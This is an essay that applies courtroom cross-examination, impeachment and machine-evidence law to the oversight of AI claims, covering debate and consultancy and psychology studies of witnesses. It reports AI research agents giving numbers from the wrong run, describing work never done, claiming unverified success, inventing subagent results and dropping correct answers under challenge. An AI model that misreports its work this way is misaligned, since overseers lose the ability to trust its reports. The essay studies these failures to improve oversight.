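# Cross-examination and the testing of AI claims: what courtroom evidence teaches AI oversight

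## What does cross-examination do, and why would an AI's claim need it?

In cross-examination, a lawyer questions a witness called by the other side at trial. In English law and the systems that grew out of it, including US law, this is the main test of whether to believe a witness's statement. People who work on AI safety face a related problem, because AI systems now produce statements that others rely on but often cannot check for themselves. Some of the methods researchers propose for dealing with this resemble trials.

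In 2026, an AI agent (a model that plans, runs code and carries out a long task by itself) wrote a scientific paper that reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) searched the agent's files and found that this number came from the baseline run, which served only as a comparison. Nobody could have noticed this from the paper alone.

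The agent wrote the paper for a benchmark. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write 15 papers each, all follow-ups to existing work in the physical and computational sciences. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent never did or gave numbers that conflicted with the logs. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled a sample of numerical claims by hand, 47 of the 53 unsupported ones were real values from the wrong run, metric or dataset rather than invented numbers. This makes them hard to catch. An automatic check for whether a number occurs anywhere in the agent's files let through 87 to 95% of the unsupported claims. It would be better to ask which run produced the number, but someone would have to do that about 147 times per paper, based on the 99 papers whose claims the researchers managed to process.

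The overseer of such a claim is the person or institution that has to decide whether to accept it, or a weaker AI system that decides on their behalf.

### How a trial tests a witness

The factfinder at a trial (a jury, or a judge sitting without one) is in much the same position. It did not see the events and has to rely on people who say they did. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) contrasts testimony with a bloodstained knife. Once someone has established where the knife came from, jurors can look at it and draw their own conclusions. But a juror who reasons perfectly from testimony can still be wrong if the witness did not deserve belief.

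The party that offers a piece of evidence, its proponent, questions its own witness first, in what is called direct examination. These questions should be open, such as "What did you see?" Then the opponent, the party whose case the evidence threatens, cross-examines the witness. The Federal Rules of Evidence limit cross-examination to the subjects of the direct examination and the witness's credibility. They also ordinarily permit leading questions, which suggest their own answer, such as "You weren't wearing your glasses, were you?" On direct examination, a leading question would let a lawyer tell a friendly witness what to say. On cross-examination, according to the legal text *§ 20.08 Key Points*, the law assumes that the witness is less open to suggestion.

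As further safeguards, the witness answers under oath, with a penalty for perjury, and the factfinder watches. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Green* (1970), the justices traced this arrangement to older trials in which prosecutors just read out written statements. Their example is Sir Walter Raleigh's 1603 treason trial. A crucial part of the case against him was a statement by a man named Cobham, who had since retracted it in writing. Raleigh demanded that Cobham appear in court, but Cobham never did, and Raleigh was convicted.

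Statements like Cobham's are hearsay, which means they were made out of court and a party offers them as proof that their content is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because the opponent cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. The legal definition covers only statements by persons, so it does not include an AI-written paper, but the paper's reader, like Raleigh's jury, has to judge claims without hearing their maker cross-examined.

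Courts also have the judge decide whether the factfinder may hear a piece of evidence (its admissibility) and the factfinder decide how much to believe it (its weight). For expert evidence, the side offering it must persuade the judge that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The judge may hold a hearing before trial to settle this. If the judge admits the evidence, the opponent can still attack it in front of the jury.

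### What the questions look for

The legal text *§ 31.02 Rationale for Hearsay Rule* uses the example of a witness who says, "I saw the accused shoot the victim," to show how much can be wrong with an assertion that sounds simple.

- Perception: the witness had a split second, from far away, without prescribed glasses.
- Memory: the shooting was ten years ago, or the witness has since heard someone else's account and absorbed it.
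- Ambiguity: "saw him shoot" may mean that the witness heard a bang, turned, and saw a man holding a gun.
- Insincerity: the witness is lying.

The committee that drafted the federal rules, whose notes accompany the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), preferred to list three factors rather than four: perception, memory and narration. It regarded sincerity as an aspect of those three. The number matters less than the fact that a fault in any of them can produce the same confident sentence. A listener who has only the sentence cannot tell which fault produced it, or whether it is true.

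The same goes for the figure of 0.9992. The agent may have read the wrong file, or lost track of which run was which over several hours of work, or used "fidelity" for something other than what a reader would assume, or picked the better-looking number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the general pattern fits reporting that has come loose from the record better than it fits invented experiments, but a wrong number in a table does not reveal its own cause. (Roth has a separate list for machines, the "black box dangers": output can be false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound.)

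Lawyers call an attack on a witness's credibility impeachment. The main witness in *California v. Green*, a 16-year-old named Melvin Porter, gave the lawyers plenty to work with. He told a police officer that Green had personally delivered a bag of marijuana to him. A week later, at a preliminary hearing, he said that Green had shown him where to find it in some bushes. At trial he said that he had taken LSD 20 minutes before Green telephoned and could not remember what happened next. An outline by the UNC School of Government lists six methods of impeachment, and Porter's evidence supplies examples for two of them:

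- Bias, motive or interest: the witness hopes that prosecutors will go easy on him in his own case.
- Mental or physical impairment: Porter was on LSD.
- Contradiction: a second witness says that the traffic light was green, not red.
- Prior inconsistent statement: Porter gave one account of the delivery to the officer and another at the hearing.
- Character for untruthfulness: a former employer testifies that the witness has a reputation for lying.
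- Criminal conviction: a court convicted the witness of fraud four years ago.

An inconsistent statement has to be the witness's own. If the conflicting account comes from somebody else, the attack is contradiction, as the UNC School of Government's *Impeachment by Prior Inconsistent Statement* explains. The methods also differ in what they can establish. Bias and bad character give a reason to doubt the source, but a biased witness may still be right. Contradiction and inconsistency are stronger in one respect, because two conflicting accounts cannot both be true, though someone still has to work out which one is false. The researchers caught the figure of 0.9992 by contradiction, since they compared the paper with the agent's own result files and did not need to question the agent.

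### The claim to test

John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar whose treatise on evidence courts have cited for a century, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth." This is the best-known statement in its favour, and lawyers and judges often repeat it, as the justices did in *California v. Green*.

People who quote Wigmore's praise of cross-examination seldom include the text around it. Stryker's *Cross-Examination* (1952) quotes the passage at length, and in it Wigmore concedes that a skilled lawyer may "make the truth appear like falsehood." He thought proper control could remedy this abuse. He supports his main claim by saying that experienced lawyers have never doubted it. This is some evidence, but it comes from the people who do the cross-examining.

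Stryker was a practising trial lawyer. His article opens by declaring that the only legitimate object of a trial is to find the truth, but a few pages later he writes that persuasion should be the lawyer's sole object in the courtroom. His practical advice mostly serves persuasion. He advises lawyers not to return to something useful that a witness has let slip, because the witness may correct it. If a witness has made an honest mistake, he says it may be wise to reveal it in the closing speech rather than get the witness to acknowledge it. If the direct examination did no damage, he recommends asking nothing. These tactics would work about as well against a truthful witness as against a liar. Defenders of the adversarial system would reply that the other side's lawyer can repair the damage, and that the truth comes out of the contest even if neither lawyer is looking for it. That is a claim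 about the system as a whole, and the profession's confidence in it is not enough to establish it.

The drafters of the federal rules noted that not everyone would agree with Wigmore, and described the faith that cross-examination exposes faulty perception, memory and narration as a "belief, or perhaps hope." Roth goes further in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, arguing that evidence law relies too much on cross-examination and that some sources, including machines, have flaws it cannot expose.

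### Oversight with and without an opponent

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. One of these methods is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before the judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question the system.

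This difference is old in law. Stryker quotes the English judge and historian James Fitzjames Stephen on French criminal courts, where the judge questioned the prisoner and the parties had to put their own questions through him. Stephen thought this was as ineffective as fighting by telling a proxy where to strike. Consultancy resembles the French procedure he described, and debate resembles the English trial. But Stephen was praising the system he worked in, and his opinion is no guide to what happens when both the witness and the opponent are AI systems.

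### What makes a claim contestable

A claim is contestable if someone with a reason to doubt it can test it, and the test can change whether anyone relies on it. This requires access to whatever the test needs, a challenger with the skill and motive to run it, a judge who can follow the challenge, and a consequence if the challenge succeeds. Trials are meant to provide all four, and AI-written research shows what happens when one is weak.

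Auditors can miss errors in a report even when they have access to the records behind it. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors checked the claims in AI research reports against records of the underlying work. One report gave an error rate as 34% when it was actually 43%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output rather than the main results table. In another case, all three auditors missed that a report had left out a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. An omission is probably harder to find than a wrong number, since nothing in the report points to it.

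The LSU Law Center's *Cross-Examination* points out that the theory that questioning brings out the truth assumes the lawyers understand the technical evidence well enough to recognise the truth. The questioner's motive may matter too, and two studies of AI research agents offer a suggestive contrast. Kim and colleagues relaunched their agents for up to five rounds to review and improve their own submissions, but still list lenient self-verification among the agents' recurring weaknesses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an orchestrating agent was explicitly told to double-check its subagents, and it caught all five cases the researchers found in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. Five cases are few, and they cannot show how much the instruction contributed, but telling an agent to look for errors may well help it find them.

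A good challenge doesn't help if the judge can't follow it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence that their human annotators saw first, including the three entries in the agent's files that best matched each number. The model still accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims. They also had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the benchmark's papers with the official prompt and rubric. The second judge passed 12 on integrity and the official judge had passed 6, so at least one of them must have misgraded several papers.

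Finally, a successful challenge must have consequences. If a witness uses a document to refresh their memory on the stand, the opponent is entitled to see it, and if the prosecution in a criminal case refuses to hand it over, the judge must strike the testimony or declare a mistrial. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an AI counterpart. A research agent that worked from prompts alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none held up to verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the system's design required results to pass verification checks.

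An overseer need not throw out every claim that fails a check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a strict automatic checker that certifies a number only when the surrounding words identify its source. In a held-out sample, it did not certify 31 claims, but the human annotators traced 19 of them to the right result. The drafters of the federal rules faced the same trade-off with witnesses. They considered the oath, personal presence and cross-examination the ideal conditions for testimony, but added that no one advocates refusing all evidence that falls short of them.

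## How well does cross-examination work on human witnesses?

Psychologists can test Wigmore's claim in a way that trial lawyers cannot, by staging an event, so that they know what happened, and then cross-examining people who saw it. If Wigmore was right, cross-examination should make the witnesses' answers more accurate, or at least make it easier to tell which witnesses to believe. Most of the experiments find neither effect, although a few find a benefit.

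### True answers that change under questioning

In 2003, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne published an experiment in which five- and six-year-olds went on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what they remembered, then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of this interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong, using questions modeled on court transcripts. For example, a child who remembered trying on handcuffs might hear that somebody must have told her to say so.

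*Disorder in the courtroom?*, a later review by Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), reports that 85% of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to change correct answers as incorrect ones, and their final accuracy was no better than guessing, even among those who had got everything right at first.

Children might also change their answers just because someone asks them twice. To check this, O'Neill and Zajac repeated the original questions to some children instead of cross-examining them. Accuracy fell in this group too, but it fell several times further under cross-examination. In another experiment, an adult who had been on the trip asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and accuracy went back to where it had started. So most of the children probably still remembered the trip and had gone along with the questioner.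 (AI models also sometimes retract correct answers when a user challenges them.)

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

Because a researcher reading from a script may be a poor substitute for a barrister, Henry, Crane and colleagues (2021) recruited six barristers with 5 to 21 years of experience in criminal law for their study *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*. About 11 months before the cross-examination, the 176 children had watched one man steal another's phone or keys. Each barrister received a defence statement containing seven false points and chose what questions to ask, with at most four challenges per point. Although the children had just listened to a recording of their first interview, all but ten (94%) accepted at least one false point,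 and five accepted all seven. Because every point was false, the experiment can't show how often a barrister would have corrected a child who was mistaken.

Transcripts of real trials show similar changes. In one set of sexual abuse cases that the Otago group examined, 75% of the complainants, aged 5 to 13, changed at least one part of their evidence under cross-examination, and some withdrew the allegation. Researchers can't tell from a transcript which version was true, as they can with a staged event.

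Adults are less easily swayed, but they also change true answers. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed people a video of a crime and exposed half of them to false details from a fellow witness. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister tried to change each person's account on four points. Of the witnesses, 73% changed their account on at least one point, though nobody did on all four, and overall accuracy fell by 26%. They altered both correct and incorrect answers. After cross-examination, those who had not heard the false details were no more accurate than those who had, so any advantage of an uncontaminated memory was gone.

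Questioning can make a witness less accurate overall even when it changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. In an online experiment, 151 adults watched a slideshow of a thief at work in a university department, answered plain questions about it, and a few days later answered a second set that was mostly in courtroom style. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. But about three-quarters of their first answers had been right, so 724 right answers became wrong, while 369 wrong answers became right.

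Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that questioning overturns, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Questioning raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*b* > *pa*, or equivalently if *p* < *b*/(*a* + *b*). With the rates in this experiment, that threshold is about 62%. If those rates held for every witness, the same questions would make a witness who was mostly guessing more accurate and one who remembered well less accurate.

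The form of the question matters a great deal. In that experiment, most of the damage came from questions with one or two negatives, such as "Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?" People who added an explanation in their own words did better on these, which suggests that some knew the answer but were confused by the grammar. Leading questions did no measurable harm. In a follow-up with 352 adults, answers to leading questions were more accurate than answers to plain ones. This may be because everyone had already answered questions about the event, which fixed the details in memory. Both experiments also used delays of only a few days, much shorter than the wait for a trial.

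Wigmore thought proper control could prevent the abuse of cross-examination. In practice, judges rarely provide that control when the witness is a child. In one survey that Zajac and colleagues cite, more than 87% of judges said they monitored the questions lawyers put to children. But researchers who read 26 New Zealand transcripts found no instance of anyone stepping in to protect a child from an inappropriate question.

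Another form of control that looks more promising is the intermediary, a trained professional whom English courts can appoint to help a vulnerable witness communicate. In the experiment with barristers, 33 of the children had one. The intermediaries advised the barristers to make one point per question and to avoid endings such as "didn't he?", and they could interrupt to object to the form of a question but not its content. On a scale of resistance to false suggestions from 0 to 2, these children scored 0.63 higher than the comparison group, after adjustment for other differences. They had also had extra preparation, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But the barristers put the same false points to both groups, so much of the damage seems to come from how lawyers ask questions, and courts could prevent it while still letting lawyers challenge the witness's account.

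### Telling liars from truthful witnesses

All of this concerns witnesses who were trying to tell the truth. A defender of Wigmore would say that cross-examination is meant to catch the ones who aren't, and there is some evidence that it does. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, staged an event for 149 children and coached some of them to lie about it, either by alleging something they had not seen or by denying something they had. Cross-examination led more of the children who had lied to tell the truth than repeating the original questions did. But it also led uncoached children to retract true allegations.

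When a child retracts a story in court, the retraction is evidence that the story was false only if liars retract more often than truthful children do. Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*. Children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent, and half the parents coached their child to claim that two things had happened that had not. Under cross-examination, the liars became more accurate and the truthful children became less accurate by a corresponding amount. The children's answers did not distinguish the two groups. With only 56 children in the final sample, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it found no evidence that cross-examination is a powerful way to discover the truth.

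Limited evidence suggests that observers can learn more from watching a cross-examination than from the answers alone. In a 1988 experiment by Turtle and Wells, witnesses were less accurate under cross-examination than under direct examination, but mock jurors who watched the videotapes were better at working out what had happened from the cross-examinations. Perhaps they noticed how a witness came to change an answer. But in a later experiment with coached children, adults who tried to tell which children were lying scored 49% after direct examination and 52% after cross-examination, where guessing would give 50%.

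Jurors can also watch how a witness behaves, which courts have long treated as one of the advantages of live testimony, but people are not good at spotting lies this way. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids. They were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, which reflects a general tendency to believe people.

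Experience and the freedom to ask questions don't seem to help much. When 30 Swedish detectives, who had been police officers for 22 years on average, interrogated mock suspects in whatever way they liked, they judged 57% of them correctly. They got the same score when they watched videos of each other's interrogations.

People may be poor at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes, or because there are few good signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared these explanations in a series of meta-analyses and mainly supported the second, that liars and truthful people do not behave very differently. If so, teaching jurors to watch more closely will achieve little, and an interviewer would do better to ask questions that make liars and truthful people give different answers.

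### Holding the evidence back

Training in a technique called strategic use of evidence helped interviewers judge suspects more accurately in a Swedish experiment published in 2006. In the experiment, 82 police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect who either had or had not committed a staged theft. All the trainees read a short case file first, and half had taken about three hours of training in the technique. The trained interviewers judged 85% of the suspects correctly, and the untrained ones 56%.

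The method relies on the suspect not knowing what evidence there is. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, the guilty suspects had stolen money from a briefcase in a shop, and the innocent ones had visited the same shop and moved the briefcase for a harmless reason. Both had therefore left fingerprints on it. An interview of this kind goes as follows:

1. The interviewer says nothing about the fingerprints and asks for a full account of the day. An innocent suspect has little reason to leave out the briefcase. A guilty one usually does better to avoid the subject.
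2. The interviewer asks narrower questions that cover the evidence without revealing it. Did you go into the shop? Did you see a briefcase? Did you touch it? These also give an innocent suspect the chance to explain the fingerprints, and they leave a guilty one with less room to invent an explanation later.
3. The guilty suspect now has to decide how much to admit without knowing what the interviewer can prove, and often denies something that the evidence contradicts.
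4. The interviewer reveals the evidence and compares it with what the suspect has said.

If the interviewer starts with the fingerprints, a guilty suspect can say that he moved the briefcase to reach something behind it. His story then fits the evidence as well as an innocent person's does, and the interviewer must again judge him by his demeanor. In the earlier experiment, 128 observers watched videos of the interviews. They judged 61% correctly when the interviewer had disclosed the evidence at the end and 42% when the interviewer had disclosed it at the start.

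The technique works better than watching demeanour because it makes liars and truthful people answer differently and gives the interviewer something definite to check. A nervous person may be lying or may just be afraid of not being believed. There are fewer innocent reasons for denying that you touched a briefcase with your fingerprints on it, though you may have forgotten. The technique is impeachment by contradiction, with the interview ordered to make a contradiction more likely.

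The 85% accuracy comes from one experiment and probably overstates how well the method works. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did, and that guilty suspects did so more when the interviewer revealed the evidence late or gradually rather than at the start. However, the data showed signs of small-study effects, where small experiments report larger effects than big ones, often because small experiments with unremarkable results go unpublished. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction looks fairly secure.

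The technique also has limits in court. The interviewer needs independent evidence that the suspect doesn't know about, but by the time of a trial, the parties have usually had to disclose much of their evidence to each other, and a witness has had months to fit a story around it. A sincere witness who is mistaken also has nothing to hide, and so no reason to avoid the dangerous topics.

### Questions that nobody asks

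In the experiments, someone always challenges the witness. At real trials, the opponent may let a false statement pass, especially if it comes from an expert. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, studied this in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009). They found transcripts of 137 trials in which a forensic analyst had testified against someone whom DNA tests later cleared. In 82 of these trials, or 60%, a prosecution analyst had drawn conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind them. The defence seldom cross-examined the analyst about these conclusions or had an expert of its own.

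Many of the errors would have been fairly obvious to someone with the right training. Before DNA testing, for example, laboratories compared blood types in stains from rape cases. If a stain contained a lot of the victim's own fluids, these could mask the attacker's type, and the test could not rule out any man. Some analysts still told jurors that only a certain percentage of men could have left the stain. A lawyer who knew about masking might have exposed the mistake with one question.

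These 137 trials are not a fair sample of all trials, because every one ended in the conviction of an innocent person. If a good cross-examination exposed an analyst and the jury acquitted, the case could not appear in the study. We therefore can't use the 60% figure to estimate how often forensic testimony is invalid, or how often cross-examination works. The study does show that invalid testimony from 72 analysts got through trials in which defence lawyers were entitled to question them. The lawyers needed money to hire someone who understood the science, and better questioning technique would not have solved the problem.

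### Good challenges that make no difference

Even when a lawyer asks the right questions, the jury has to use the answers well. Mistaken eyewitnesses are a hard case, because they believe what they say. A police officer who tells a witness that she picked the right person from a line-up can make her sound surer than her memory justifies, and observers then find it harder to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2023), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, had 128 people watch eyewitness testimony with or without a cross-examination, and found that the cross-examination did not undo the effect of the feedback.

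Mistaken identifications still contribute to wrongful convictions in the United States, England and Wales, and the Netherlands, according to the review *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*. Better police procedure can prevent some of them, but courts need a way to recognise the rest. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* concludes that no existing legal safeguard consistently makes jurors attend to the things that affect an eyewitness's accuracy. It recommends a checklist that takes jurors through how the police interviewed the witness, how they ran the identification, and the conditions at the time of the crime. Three studies found that the checklist helped, though the person who devised it also took part in testing it. This seems a sensible direction, since jurors who know that praise from a police officer inflates a witness's confidence can take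 that praise into account.

Jurors do respond to challenges to expert witnesses, but not necessarily to the right ones. William Thompson and Nicholas Scurich (2019) gave jurors at a county courthouse a hypothetical case that depended on a bite-mark expert. In some versions, the expert admitted under cross-examination that his interpretation was subjective, or that he had known irrelevant facts about the case that might have biased him. Jurors found him less credible after these admissions and were less likely to convict.

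A party can also call an opposing expert. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) varied whether the first expert's research was sound or flawed and whether a second expert appeared to rebut it. The rebuttal made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, not just of the flawed research, even when the second expert specifically discussed the first one's methods. These experiments used different cases and tested different questions, so they don't show whether an opposing expert works better than cross-examination. But general scepticism doesn't help jurors tell which expert to trust, and a lawyer with a weak case can exploit it by hiring an expert to disagree with the other side's.

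However, jurors can apparently make allowance for a retraction that a lawyer obtained by confusing a child. In an experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, mock jurors read about a child who withdrew an abuse allegation under cross-examination. The conviction rate fell when the questions had suited the child's age, but did not fall significantly when they had not.

### Lies that people never tell

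Cross-examination may have its main effect before the trial starts. A person who expects hostile questions may decide not to lie, and an expert who expects them may recheck a calculation or claim a little less. Most of these experiments would miss this effect because they start with a witness who has already given an account and measure what happens to it afterwards. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to tell some witnesses beforehand that they will be cross-examined, tell others that they won't, and compare the two groups' initial accounts. They would also need to give the witnesses a real reason to lie, which is hard to do ethically.

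The reply is reasonable, and it means the experiments cannot show that trials would be just as accurate without cross-examination. The strength of the effect depends on what liars expect, and they may judge the danger badly. After the Swedish interviews, 42% of the liars who had faced a trained interviewer thought they had been convincing, but only 14% had. As for experts, the transcripts Garrett and Neufeld collected suggest that analysts in those years had little reason to fear questions about invalid statistics.

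Cross-examination can also deter honest witnesses. Zajac and colleagues cite interviews in which many children who had testified about sexual abuse said they would not report it if it happened again. Some of their parents said they would not put a child through the process again.

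## How does evidence law treat a witness that is a machine?

In 2003, US officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the country after an earlier deportation. He said he had still been in Mexico, waiting for instructions from a smuggler. One officer testified that she had recorded their position with a GPS device. The prosecution also had a Google Earth image on which the program had put a digital tack, labelled with the coordinates, on the US side of the border.

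The defence objected that the tack was hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the tack made a clear assertion and would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it. But the court rejected the objection because a program had placed the tack, and the federal rules define hearsay as a statement by a person. By the same reasoning, the output of any machine falls outside the hearsay rule, however much a case depends on it.

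The judges knew that machines can be wrong, but thought that the rules on authentication would deal with this. To authenticate an item, its proponent must show that it is what the proponent says it is. For the output of a process, this can mean evidence that the process "produces an accurate result", but the standard is low: the judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could think so. A judge can also take judicial notice of a fact, which means accepting it without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. (English courts have gone further and presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.)

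The defence could question the officer about how she used the GPS device, but it had nobody to question about how Google Earth turns coordinates into a point on an image. That probably did little harm here, since anyone who doubts the tack can enter the same coordinates into another map, but many machines that produce evidence are much harder to check.

### Who is left to question

Defendants in US criminal cases can also invoke the Sixth Amendment, which gives them the right to confront "the witnesses against" them. If a statement is "testimonial", which roughly means that someone made it to serve as evidence, prosecutors generally can't use it to prove that what it says is true unless the defence has a chance to cross-examine whoever made it.

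Most courts have held that a machine is not a witness in this sense. In one case that Roth discusses, the prosecution relied on data from a gas chromatograph, an instrument that had tested the defendant's blood for alcohol and the drug PCP. The defendant argued that the data were statements by the laboratory's technicians. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, because the technicians had no personal knowledge of what was in the blood and could only refer to the printout. Roth thinks this part of the reasoning is right, because someone who builds a machine to observe events has not observed them. But she argues that if the machine is the source of the claim, someone should be able to test it.

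In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court considered TrueAllele, a probabilistic genotyping program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to or away from a given person. The defendant argued that he had a right to confront the program's source code. The court rejected this argument and upheld the trial judge's refusal to order disclosure of the code. The defendant's lawyers could still question Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele and testified at the trial.

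In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the missing witness was a human analyst who had tested suspected drugs and left the laboratory before the trial. Prosecutors instead called a colleague who had taken no part in the tests. He read her notes and report and gave what he called his own opinion, which matched hers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that if an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the jury is hearing them for their truth. The defendant may therefore have a right to question the analyst. The justices left the Arizona courts to decide whether her notes were testimonial.

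It is unclear how far *Smith* extends. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, heard in May that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on a testimonial report without describing it to the jury. Most seem not to allow it.

Together, these decisions give prosecutors an odd incentive to use machines instead of human analysts. The prosecution may have to produce a human analyst who writes a report for trial, but there may be nobody to produce if a machine does the same analysis and prints the result. Roth gives this as one reason to extend the right of confrontation to some machines, especially proprietary software written for litigation. She thinks the right should guarantee a meaningful chance to impeach the source, by whatever method suits it.

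### What can go wrong in a machine

The usual argument for exempting machines from the hearsay rule is that they lack the human weaknesses the rule guards against. Roth answers that machines have black box dangers, which include counterparts to most of those weaknesses.

| Human weakness | Machine counterpart | Examples from Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Falsehood by design: people program the machine to mislead, or it learns to mislead as a way of reaching a goal | Volkswagen's software gave misleading emissions figures during pollution tests; in one experiment, robots learned to suppress information that would lead other robots to food |
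| Ambiguity | Inarticulateness: the output is imprecise, or means something other than what the reader assumes | A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct gives a misleading reading for the room; a bathroom scale no longer starts at zero after a knock |
| Misperception | Analytical error: mistaken code, poor assumptions or unsuitable training data | A breath-alcohol machine needs programming to tell drinking alcohol from acetone; a system with few training examples may infer a pattern that does not exist |
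| Faulty memory | None, since Roth doubts that machines suffer memory loss | |

Roth wrote in 2017, and the last row may need updating for AI agents, which can lose track of earlier work during a long task.

Inarticulateness is the easiest of these to overlook, because the machine may be working as designed. Roth's human example is an eyewitness who tells the police he is "damn sure" he has picked out the robber. On the witness stand, he might explain that he means about 80% sure. If he never testifies and an officer repeats his words, the jury may take him to mean 99%. A diagnostic program's report of the "most likely" cause of death is ambiguous in the same way, and a jury that sees only the output can't ask what the phrase means.

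She would rather give juries the information they need to judge a machine's output than have courts exclude risky machines as they exclude hearsay. She proposes safeguards for each stage. Before anyone uses a machine to produce evidence, its makers should follow testing protocols, and people with competing interests might help choose its assumptions. Before trial, the opponent should be able to run the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. The opponent should also receive the machine's earlier outputs, just as US prosecutors must hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses. Source code should be available where a meaningful test requires it.

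At trial, the opponent could impeach the machine by showing that it gave inconsistent results or malfunctioned, or that the people who built it were biased. Where the accuracy of the inputs matters, a court could require the person who entered them to testify. Judges could warn juries about machines that people tend to trust too much. For especially risky machines, the law could require corroboration, as some US states do before a jury can convict on an accomplice's testimony.

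Most of this happens outside the courtroom, and much of it would also help with the human witnesses discussed in the last section. For example, a recording of a line-up might show a police officer encouraging the eyewitness.

### The judge's test for expert evidence

Courts already have a test for claims that jurors cannot easily judge for themselves, which is the standard for expert evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must be based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied, and the expert's knowledge must help the jury. Lawyers call a pretrial hearing on reliability a *Daubert* or *Frye* hearing, after two cases.

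*Frye* was a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, a device that measured blood pressure. The court refused to admit the results because the relevant scientists had not generally accepted the method. Some states, including New York, still apply this test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced it in federal courts with a more flexible one, and suggested that judges consider:

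- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and its results have been published
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards for how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

These questions suit machines fairly well, and none requires the machine to answer anything. But Roth thinks judges are too easily satisfied. They generally admit a program's output once validation studies show a low error rate and its principles seem sound. Those studies often use clean samples, whereas analysts turn to software for degraded and complicated ones. A program can also carry out a sound method incorrectly. Roth wants courts to count software engineers as part of the relevant scientific community and to ask whether the program meets their standards.

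Outputs that have no known right answer pose a further problem. DNA programs report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Researchers can test how often a program wrongly links an innocent person to a sample by making samples from known people, but they can't as easily test whether a likelihood ratio of 10 trillion should have been 1 trillion.

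The justices in *Daubert* expected some shaky evidence to be admitted, and they relied on vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions to deal with it. If a party offers a machine's output without an expert, the opponent has no expert to cross-examine about it, and it isn't even clear that Rule 702 applies.

### Testing the process

In *Beyond the Witness* (2019), Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn argue that evidence law focuses too much on witnesses. In 1719, trials depended mostly on eyewitnesses and confessions. Now they often depend on laboratory reports, chemical tests and computer records, which come from standardised processes. Oaths and cross-examination reveal little about a process, so Cheng and Nunn say the opposing party should instead get fuller disclosure of how it works and evidence of how often it is wrong when tested on cases with known answers.

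Cheng and Nunn also conclude that live testimony about a process is often a waste of time. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a chemist's sworn certificate that a substance was cocaine unless the chemist testified. Cheng and Nunn think this was a mistake. A chemist who runs the same test every day will not remember a particular one months later, so there is little to gain from asking about it.

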